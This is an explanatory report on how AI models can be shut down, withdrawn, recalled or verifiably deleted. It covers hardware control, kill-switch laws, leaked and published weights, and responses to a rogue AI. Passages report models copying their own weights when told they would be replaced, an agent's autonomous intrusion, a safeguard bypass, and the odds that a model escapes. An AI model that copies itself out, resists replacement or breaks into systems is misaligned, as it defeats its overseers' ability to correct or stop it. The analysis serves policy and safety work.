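If the hardware is switched off during training, the run loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that is half an hour on average. On 10,000 GPUs, half an hour is 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. For a $100 million run, that is 0.01% of the cost.

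A power cut can therefore permanently destroy the unsaved working state of particular instances. This is useful if an agent was carrying out a harmful plan, because a new instance will have no information about the plan unless it can read the old one's notes or transcript. But the new instance has the same weights, so it may well do something similar if someone gives it the same task.

Everything on the drives and tapes remains after the power is cut, including the final weights, the checkpoints, the code and the logs. The cut may spoil a file the computer was writing at that moment, such as a half-finished checkpoint, but the previous checkpoint is still there. Flash memory slowly leaks charge without power, and a heavily worn drive may start to lose data after a year or so on a shelf. This is not a reliable way to delete a model, since hard disks and tapes can last much longer and an owner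 can copy the file to a new drive whenever an old one begins to fail.

If the developer serves the model from several sites, customers may not notice a power cut at one of them, because the developer's software sends their requests to the others.

### What a restart needs

Running the model again requires the weights, the code, enough chips, an operator to start it, and the decryption keys if the files are encrypted. A data centre usually still has all of these when its power is restored.

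When the power returns, software may restart the model without anyone deciding that it should. Developers commonly instruct their deployment software to keep a certain number of instances running, and it replaces any that are missing. Loading a 1 TB model from a server's own drives at 10 GB per second would take 100 seconds. Anyone who wants the model to stay off has to change the software's instructions as well as cut the power.

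Chips are the hardest of the five to hide, but running a model takes only a few, compared with the 10,000 or more that Barnett gives for training one. The minimum depends mostly on memory, because all the weights have to fit. A single server with eight 140 GB GPUs has 1,120 GB, enough for a 1 TB model and some working state. A company that trained the model on 100,000 of these GPUs could run 12,500 copies of it on the same hardware.

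This difference matters to anyone who hopes to keep a model switched off by guarding the hardware. Suppose a country has a million GPUs and its inspectors can account for 99.9% of them. Secret training would be very slow, since a 90-day training run on 10,000 GPUs would take about two and a half years on the missing 1,000. But those 1,000 could run 125 copies of an existing model that needs eight GPUs per copy. If one group might hold all the missing GPUs, the inspectors would have to account for all but seven of the country's GPUs to prevent even one copy from running.

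GPUs aren't necessary either. An ordinary server with more than 1 TB of main memory can do the same arithmetic slowly. If it has to read 1 TB of weights for each word, at 400 GB per second, each word takes 2.5 seconds. Many large models are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each word. That speed is too slow for a commercial service, but one person could get a 500-word page in about 20 minutes.

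A determined group can rent chips, rewrite code and hire an operator, but it has no similar way to replace the weights or, if they are encrypted, the keys. A shutdown that removes only the chips or the operator is therefore easier to reverse than one that also secures the weights or keys.

### Whether control of the hardware is enough

The idea of controlling machines through their power supply is almost as old as computers. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) said that if machines came to think more intelligently than people, humans would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only in passing, while making a point about human pride, and did not argue that it would work. In another talk from about the same time, he said there would be "no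 question of the machines dying". Still, there were so few computers in 1951 that whoever controlled their power would have controlled every place where a program could run.

The modern case for relying on hardware starts from the fact that stored weights can't answer a question or break into a computer until somebody loads them onto chips. Chips are also much easier to track than files. Anyone with access to a model can copy it onto a portable drive, but making an advanced chip takes one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed. According to Barnett, a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

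Unlike deletion, controlling the hardware also works on copies nobody knows about. A forgotten backup is harmless as long as every machine that could run it is under guard. And the owner keeps the weights, in case investigators need them or the shutdown turns out to have been a mistake.

Turing didn't hold this view, and few people defend it in full. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to rely on a limited version, since it would have a developer stop a dangerous model while preserving its weights. Barnett describes a much stronger version as a last resort for rival states that don't trust any system for monitoring what chips are doing. They could power off or physically disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors check, but they would lose the economic benefits of the AI systems they already run, including the safe ones.

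Barnett himself disagrees. He thinks that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm or help to create another that could, governments would have to control the hardware that can run it. They could try to detect forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also need to supervise small clusters as well as the large ones used for training. At a minimum, he would monitor what the developer runs and watch for anyone smuggling the weights out, though he warns that a copy may have left before the monitoring began. He thinks all this would be so difficult that never training such a model would be far easier.

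The strongest reason for this view is that the control has to last as long as any copy does. If the control has a 2% chance of failing each year, for instance because a government loses interest or a guard takes a bribe, the chance of at least one failure over 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The task also grows as hardware improves. If the memory on a typical chip doubles every three years, then in nine years one chip will hold what takes eight today, so the guards will have to watch ever smaller machines.

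Barnett's side seems right that stored copies make permanent control necessary. But deleting them would not always end that need, because once others can cheaply train an equivalent model, governments would have to control the hardware whether or not the original still existed. Deletion helps most in the years before that happens. It could remove the need for control altogether only if the danger is unique to one set of weights.

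### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, from every customer and then brought it back. It had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had imposed the controls. The directive told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.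 CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reason for it, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had a strong commercial interest in getting the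 model back online.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on June 26. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

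Anthropic doesn't say what it did with the weights during the suspension, but it almost certainly kept them, since it could offer the model again a day after the controls ended. For the last few days of the suspension, the underlying model was answering requests from American organizations as Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic's announcement describes a change to the safeguards around the model but doesn't mention retraining the model itself.

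The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. Anthropic announced the suspension on the day it received the directive, and customers had no files to return because they had only ever used the model over the internet. The case also suggests that the developer is likely to be the one who loads the files again. Anthropic said on the first day that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will usually want it back, and a shutdown that depends on the developer's cooperation has to hold despite that.

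### How laws define shutdown

The best-known legal definition of an AI shutdown comes from *SB 1047*, a California bill that never became law. Before training a very large model, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, and of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controls. Derivatives include a copy combined with other software.

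The definition covers only what the developer controls, so a copy that somebody else had downloaded could keep running after a "full" shutdown. It also concerns only operation, so a developer could have completed a full shutdown without deleting any files. The bill's drafters had evidently thought about stored models, though, because elsewhere the bill lists a developer's "storage" of a model among the activities that could cause or enable a critical harm.

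The bill would have placed a similar duty on companies that rent out computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have needed to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This is a sensible precaution, because the company can act even if the developer refuses or can't be reached. Shutting down those resources would also have left the customer's stored weights in place.

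Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Gibson Dunn, *Regulating the Future*, 2024). Two years later, he issued an executive order asking an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. In *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, Chen (2026) describes this as a step towards a kill switch.

An early version of Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using an AI system to run critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The user would also have needed a plan for operating the facility without the AI. This kind of shutdown would have ended the model's control of the facility but could have left the model running.

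MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that legislators dropped the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. The law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards. The user can write this policy after the system is in operation, and can comply with the law without being able to switch the AI off.

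The federal AI Kill Switch Act would go further, but only for the largest developers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, gained unauthorized access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by reducing the system's computing power or disabling one ability. The developer would carry out the order, since the bill gives the department no direct access to the company's servers. Violating an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's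 *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also worried that companies would do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His first objection has some force, because an order has to pass through officials and then the company's staff, while software can act in seconds. But that is a reason for companies to prepare their own switches in advance, which the bill would also require.

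Shutting down a widely used model can itself cause harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses relying on a model could have their work disrupted overnight. SB 1047 would have required developers shutting down a model to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Someone in charge of a hospital or power grid that depends on a model may hesitate to stop it, even if the switch works well.

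Several other bills on controlling AI systems were before Congress by early October 2026, but ITPro said it could be months before any became law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it dangerously unclear what the proposed switches would shut off. A clear law would specify separately whether the developer must stop the instances, end customers' access, lock up the weights or erase them. In an emergency, the developer might need to do the first three immediately and erase the weights only after an investigation.

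### When every copy is in known hands

A shutdown works well if a developer and two cloud companies hold all the copies of a model and all three want it off. They can stop every instance within minutes, and no customer can start another. They don't need to find every old checkpoint on the first day, because a checkpoint does nothing until one of the three loads it. If a false alarm prompted the shutdown, they can restart the model.

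The shutdown lasts only as long as all three companies stick to it and keep their copies secure. New managers might want the revenue, or one engineer might start an instance for an experiment. Cutting the power protects against neither, because the companies will soon want the same chips for other work.

Encrypting the weights offers better protection. The companies could encrypt every stored copy, erase the unencrypted ones, and use a standard mathematical technique to split the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. Two shares reveal nothing about the key. If five people in different organizations each held one share, no single company could restart the model, and a thief who stole a drive would get only encrypted data. Investigators could still examine the weights if three of the five people agreed.

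The same arrangement allows the shutdown to become a deletion later. If no one has copied the shares or kept the key, destroying any three shares leaves only two, which are too few to ever rebuild the key.

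## Models whose copies are outside the developer's control

Splitting a decryption key among five people protects only the copies that the three companies hold. A copy can end up elsewhere if the developer publishes the weights, if somebody leaks or steals them, or if the model copies them out itself. Everyone who downloaded published weights has a copy, and a thief who stole weights wants to keep them. If a model has copied itself onto somebody's server, the server's owner could delete it and would probably want to, but may not know it is there.

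### Published weights

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, had 2.96 million public model pages by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's own figures. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable models released there between June 16 and July 14, 2026, the largest with 952 billion weights. Together they had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days, counting only the original pages. Small models are downloaded much more often. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller models in the Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

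Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model exist. A company's server may download the same model every time it restarts, which raises the count each time but leaves only one copy on its drive. This is probably why a small model for comparing sentences reached 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. The count can also be too low, since a university that downloads a model once and passes it to 200 students adds only one download.

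Counting a published model's derivatives, the new models people have built from it, gives a better idea of how widely it has spread. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the popularity of open models, uses both measures. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Some derivatives are small adjustments that work only with the original weights, but others are complete models.

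Many people also convert models to GGUF, a file format that makes them easier to run on ordinary computers. A conversion contains all the weights, usually in compressed form. Hugging Face found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team had published only 54. If the team deleted all 54, more than 99.8% of the conversions would still be online.

#### What a takedown removes

The developer can ask Hugging Face to remove the rest. Removing a page stops new downloads from it and breaks any software that fetches the model from that address. This is worth doing because many users would not look for the model elsewhere. But Hugging Face has to identify every page that contains the weights, including converted copies under other names, and people can upload the model again.

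The host also has to delete the copies in its own storage. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* explains that a file uploaded with older software goes first to one storage system and then to a newer one. A model's weights may therefore be in both for a while, as well as in any backups.

A takedown does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people have a model on their own drives and 99% of them delete it, any of the other 1,000 can publish it again. For there to be an even chance that nobody keeps a copy, each person's chance of failing to delete it would have to be only about one in 144,000.

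People who have downloaded a model may have no legal duty to delete it. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permanent permission to copy and share them. A developer that uses this licence can later stop publishing the model but can't cancel the permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter. If a user breaks its terms, Meta can end that user's licence and the user must then delete the model, but Meta would first have to find out who had broken the terms.

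Some users depend on having a model that nobody can withdraw. When Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse the code from an attack on their systems in 2026, the safety rules of the leading closed models blocked their requests. The staff instead ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Neither its developer nor a government could have cut off that copy the way Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5.

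#### Recall under European law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability, withdraw it from the market, or recall it. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can comply with a recall by closing access. It is less clear what a recall would mean for weights that people have downloaded.

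The Act defines recall for an AI system, meaning a finished product, but not separately for a model. Recall covers any measure aimed at getting the system back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. If the same definition applies to models, a developer could satisfy it by making a serious attempt, even if some copies survived, because the measure only has to be "aimed" at one of those results.

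Such an attempt might include removing the weights from every host that cooperates, warning known users, and asking companies to stop using the model in their products. But the developer may not know who the users are if they could download the model without giving their names. The developer also can't disable the model remotely, because the downloaded file is only a list of numbers and the user chooses the software that runs it. Many of the copies will also be outside the EU.

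Recalls of physical products also miss some items, but a carmaker that repairs 90% of the cars with faulty brakes still prevents most of the accidents. Recalling 90% of the copies of a dangerous model could do much less good, because anyone who wanted to misuse it would keep their copy. The power to recall a model can't ensure that the model is gone, but it is still useful against companies that have built the model into their products, since they have customers and reputations to protect.

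#### Models that nobody keeps

A published model can still be lost. Hugging Face found that about 2.5 million models on its site, or 85.6%, had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the creator of one of these models deleted it, and most of the downloads had been automatic tests, there might soon be no copies left.

Publicly funded archives have mostly concentrated on code. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, holds more than 27 billion source files from 421 million projects, and its collection passed 2 petabytes (2,000 TB) in 2025, according to Software Heritage (2026). By comparison, Hugging Face's engineers had moved well over a dozen petabytes of models and datasets to their new storage system alone. Software Heritage says its mission is to preserve source code that people can read, and it does not actively archive the executable programs made from that code. Model weights are not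 source code either, so a developer can't assume that the archive has a copy.

The code that runs a model is therefore more likely to survive than an obscure model's weights. In *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org*, the programmer Simon Willison describes looking for a small program that a British government department had published. The original page was gone, but he found a full copy in the Software Heritage archive and put it back online. The archive also resists some removal requests. Its *content policy* gives an example of misuse in which an owner switches a program to a closed licence and then asks the archive to remove the earlier open version.

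Models that few people wanted are the most likely to disappear. Many people would download a powerful model within hours, and more companies now publish such models. The Chinese technology company Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). A government that wanted to keep dangerous weights off the internet would have to persuade all these companies not to publish them, because withdrawing the weights even a day later may be too late.

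### Leaks and theft

In 2023, Meta lost control of language models it had not meant to publish. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them.

The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, and GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a program that people had been using to download the weights. That program did not contain the weights, and removing it did not affect people who already had them or were sharing them through BitTorrent.

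Within weeks, programmers had compressed the smallest model enough to run on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and licensed it for most commercial uses. The takedown requests may have made the first version slightly harder to find, but they did not bring it back under Meta's control.

Meta's case also shows that sharing weights with a limited group is risky, since one recipient was enough for the model to spread. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop a model from spreading if only a few people had received it, but verifying that none of them had copied it further would be extremely difficult.

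A thief who wants to use a model secretly is harder to deal with than someone who posts it on a message board. The developer may never discover the theft, because copying leaves the original unchanged. If the developer does find out, it can ask a court to order the thief to delete the weights, but a court order is little help against a foreign intelligence service or a thief the developer can't identify.

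#### How long a theft takes

The time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection, so a 1 TB model (8 trillion bits) takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The table assumes the connection runs at full speed and carries nothing else.

| Connection speed | 1 TB model | Same model compressed to 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
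| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |

LLaMA was much smaller. Its four models together took up about 235 GB, which a household with a 100-megabit connection could download in a little over five hours.

A developer can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. This is practical because those computers mainly need to send out text, which takes up little space. If the limit were 10 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take 100 days, during which the developer could notice the theft. The limit only works if it covers every way of taking data out, including portable drives, which an employee could use to copy the weights without going through the network.

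### Models that copy themselves

An AI agent with access to its own weights could in principle send them to another computer and start a new instance there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models perform some of the tasks this requires. In controlled settings, success rates on some of these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to 2025. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that a model that passes them could still fail in real conditions.

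A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may have a much lower chance of escaping, because escape could require several successes in a row. If copying itself took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the model would have about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of completing all five. At 5% per step, the chance would be about one in three million. If the model could make 20 independent attempts at 8% each, it would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody noticed a failed attempt and stopped it.

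The institute's figures don't cover the models released in 2026, which are much better at long computing tasks. The figures also measure only whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would try. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in December 2024 that some models had tried to copy their own weights to another server. The weight files were fakes, and the researchers had given the models strong instructions to pursue a goal and shown them that their developers planned to replace them.

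No developer or outside investigator appears to have confirmed a real case of a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. The closest publicly known incident is the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face called it the first known case of an autonomous agent carrying out a sustained intrusion on its own initiative. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

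An agent can break into another company's computers without copying its weights there, because it only has to send commands. The developer can then end the intrusion by stopping the agent's instances. But if the agent has also copied its weights elsewhere, the new copy keeps running after those instances stop, and someone has to find it to shut it down.

The owner of a computer that holds a copy can delete the copy. If the computer is a hacked server, its owner has good reason to investigate, since a large model takes up most of the server's memory and slows down everything else. But if an agent has rented the server under a false name and pays its bills, the cloud company may take it for an ordinary customer. Barnett points out that some models able to spread on their own might be far from capable of large-scale harm. These could be a nuisance that administrators clean up as they do computer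 viruses.

### Fighting a model that has spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, considers a far worse situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that an uncontrolled AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He also assumes that it can function without human maintainers and affect both computer systems and the physical world. Vermeer examines three things the United States could do on its own and at short notice: set off an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or deploy software designed to fight the AI. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

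#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a brief, powerful electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits below and may damage them. The strongest field is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly increases the strength of the field.

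One explosion could affect more than 1 million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the maximum field. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres would get more than 75% of the maximum. At that strength, covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

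Even then, many computers might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field tenfold, so the 500 volts in the small antenna would fall to 50. Their materials and design may give large data centres similar protection, and Barnett adds that some have shielding built specifically against these pulses. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

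The attack is also a poor way to delete a model. Long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so equipment connected to the power grid and communication lines is the most vulnerable. An unplugged backup drive in a metal cabinet should be among the safest. The pulse might destroy the power grid and leave a complete copy of the weights intact. Vermeer warns that if the AI could be restored from backups, people would have crippled the infrastructure they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

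#### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the connections between computers could stop an AI from spreading further and keep its instances from working together. But the internet has no single off switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the physical connections.

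Directing traffic depends on many organizations, and most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States. The directory is more concentrated. Twelve organizations operate its 13 main servers, and nine of those organizations are headquartered in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses it needed could work without the directory.

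Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and about 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which rely on the internet. None of these measures would delete any copy of the AI, and people would have to organize the search for copies without the internet.

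#### Software to hunt the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the AI. One version, which he calls *digital vermin*, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. The other, *hunter/killer AI*, would look for the hostile model and try to delete it. Unlike an electromagnetic pulse, it is meant to leave the computers intact.

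To find every copy, hunter/killer AI would have to break into computers around the world and adapt to a capable opponent. The more freedom its makers gave it to do that, the more likely they would be to lose control of it too. It also couldn't search a drive that was switched off. It might have a large advantage in computing power, since its makers could run it on entire data centres while the hostile AI could use only the computers it could take over. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other options but calls it highly speculative.

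#### The case for prevention

Vermeer concludes that the existing tools may not be effective, so it is imperative to prevent such a crisis. He also wants governments to plan together so that each could respond quickly within its own territory. If officials know which data centres are running the AI, cutting power to those centres is likely to be better than a nuclear explosion.

His pessimism applies to drastic measures one country could take alone, and the paper doesn't show that a coordinated response would fail. He also assumes an AI far more capable and independent than any confirmed to exist. Ordinary police work and help from cloud companies might be enough against a weaker AI, or one that had reached only a few countries.

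Other RAND work comes to a similar view. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise that they ran four times with different participants, who played senior American security officials. The participants first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. This isn't independent evidence, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide and Vermeer was one of the exercise's organizers.

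The exercise was more informative about what officials would need. Before participants knew the source of the attack, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. They wanted secure communications and backup systems, a way to identify the attacker quickly, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

### Whether a surviving copy has anywhere to run

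A more optimistic reply is that a large model needs scarce chips to run. Even if thousands of people have the file, few have a computer that can run it at a useful speed. An AI that had copied itself onto ordinary laptops couldn't run at a useful speed either.

The largest open-weight model released in 2026 has 2.78 trillion weights, according to The AI Wire. At one byte per weight, it would need at least 20 GPUs with 140 GB of memory each. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would reduce this to 10. Ten such GPUs are too expensive for nearly all households, but a medium-sized company, a university or a criminal group with some money could easily afford them. Downloads on Hugging Face reflect the cost, with models under 1 billion weights accounting for 83% of downloads and those over 100 billion for only 1%.

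Chips limit the number of instances much more than they limit the number of copies. Someone who wants help with one dangerous project may need only one instance, which can run on a few rented GPUs. An AI that wanted to run 10,000 instances of a 1 TB model would need 80,000 GPUs. At about 1 kilowatt each, including cooling, they would use 80 megawatts, as much as a small city. Few data centres are that large, and their owners would notice if someone else were using all their equipment. The scarcity of chips would therefore seriously hinder the kind of worldwide takeover that Vermeer considers, but would hinder a thief or terrorist only slightly.

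Governments could try to preserve this scarcity. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. These buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He also wants new chips to include tamper-resistant technology that confirms their location. But smuggled chips leave few records, and although most AI chips are still in the United States, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

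Better small models also weaken the argument. A 1 TB model will still need about 1 TB of memory in five years, or perhaps half that after compression, but developers keep finding ways to fit the same abilities into fewer weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that could run on one high-end gaming GPU matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That comparison relies on standard tests, and small models often do worse on other tasks, so the real lag may be longer.

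If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes up 1 TB today would have an equivalent of about 31 GB after five years, small enough for a gaming GPU with 32 GB. If it halved every two years, the same reduction would take ten years. Until then, guarding large clusters of chips could keep an escaped model from running widely. After that, someone who wanted its abilities could run the smaller model at home and wouldn't need the escaped file.

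## Proving to others that a model has been deleted

When a developer announces that it has destroyed every copy of a model, a rival government that fears the model has to decide whether to believe the developer. The more valuable the model is, the stronger the developer's reason to keep a copy.

An inspector can find out whether a particular server is empty by examining it. But the claim that no copy exists covers every drive in the world, including those the inspector has never heard of. A search that finds nothing is useful only if it would probably have found a copy that was there. If *h* is the chance, before the search, that the developer has hidden a copy, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that a copy exists after an unsuccessful search is

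*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose the rival starts with a 20% suspicion that a hidden copy exists. If a search that would find such a copy 90% of the time finds nothing, the suspicion falls to about 2.4%. If the copy would be on a portable drive in somebody's home, the search might have only a 5% chance of finding it, and finding nothing would lower the suspicion only to about 19%.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". Even tamper-proof logs of a training run might not account for every copy, he warns, because someone could extract the weights through a *side channel*, a physical by-product of computing such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it owns the building and employs the guards, so inspectors would need safeguards against the developer as well as against thieves. This is largely why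 Barnett would respond to a catastrophically dangerous model with lasting surveillance of the chips that could run it, even if its developer said it had been deleted.

### Proving that one machine is empty

An inspector can get good evidence that a device holds nothing else by filling it up. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), worked out how to do this for small sensors that might be infected with malicious software. An infected sensor could lie about what is in its memory, so their method relies only on how much memory it has:

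1. The verifier, a computer that the inspector controls, generates as many random bits as the device can store.
2. It sends them to the device, which writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all the bits back.
4. The verifier checks that they match.

Random bits have no pattern, so the device can't compress them. If it returns all of them correctly, it must have used its whole memory to store them, leaving no room for anything else. This argument works however fast the device computes.

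Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik ask the device for a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a long file, that also depends on a secret key. The key is the last bits of the random data, at least 128 of them. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it must first store everything that comes before. Without a key, the device could update the hash as each piece of random data arrived, throw the piece away, and leave its old contents untouched.

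They tried this on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Receiving the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest of three fingerprint methods took another 28.

The verifier can save time by checking only a random sample of the memory. In one of Perito and Tsudik's examples, a device has 5,120 blocks, 51 of which still hold old data, and the verifier checks 512. The chance of catching at least one of those 51 is 1 − (1 − 51/5,120)⁵¹², or about 99.4%. (The paper prints 99.94%, which looks like a mistake.) Sampling is much worse at finding something small. A 32-byte encryption key fits in a single block, so a check of 512 blocks would miss it about 90% of the time. If the developer might have an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere, the verifier should check the whole memory for the key.

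#### Help from outside

A device that still holds its old data can pass the test by forwarding the random data to another computer with spare memory, which calculates the answer and sends it back. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test, and they suggest jamming its radio to make sure. They also assume that nobody has changed the hardware, since an extra memory chip could hold the old contents.

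*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the device needn't be completely cut off, as long as outside help is slow. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for the contents of a random block, times the reply, and repeats this many times. An honest device reads each block from its own memory, while one that has stored the block with an accomplice has to fetch it. If the accomplice is 150 metres away, this adds at least a microsecond, because no signal travels faster than light. If the device has kept a fraction *f* of its memory for something else, its chance of answering *r* questions correctly is roughly (1 − *f*)ʳ. With 3% kept back, a verifier asking 200 questions would catch it more than 99% of the time.

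In another of their protocols, which suits devices with slow connections, the verifier sends only a short starting value, and the device generates the filling data from it. The calculation is designed so that a device that has discarded a block can't recompute it in time to answer.

Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their protocols from tools that make old data unrecoverable by forensic techniques. The protocols show that a device has filled its memory with new data, but a laboratory might still find traces of the old data.

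#### Filling an AI server

An AI server has tens of millions of times as much storage as Perito and Tsudik's sensor. The table assumes a server with eight GPUs with 140 GB of memory each, 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of flash drives. It also assumes that the network connection runs at full speed throughout.

| Part of the server | Capacity | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
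|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1.12 TB | 90 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Main memory | 2 TB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Flash drives | 30 TB | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| **Total** | **33.12 TB** | **44 minutes** | **7 hours 22 minutes** |

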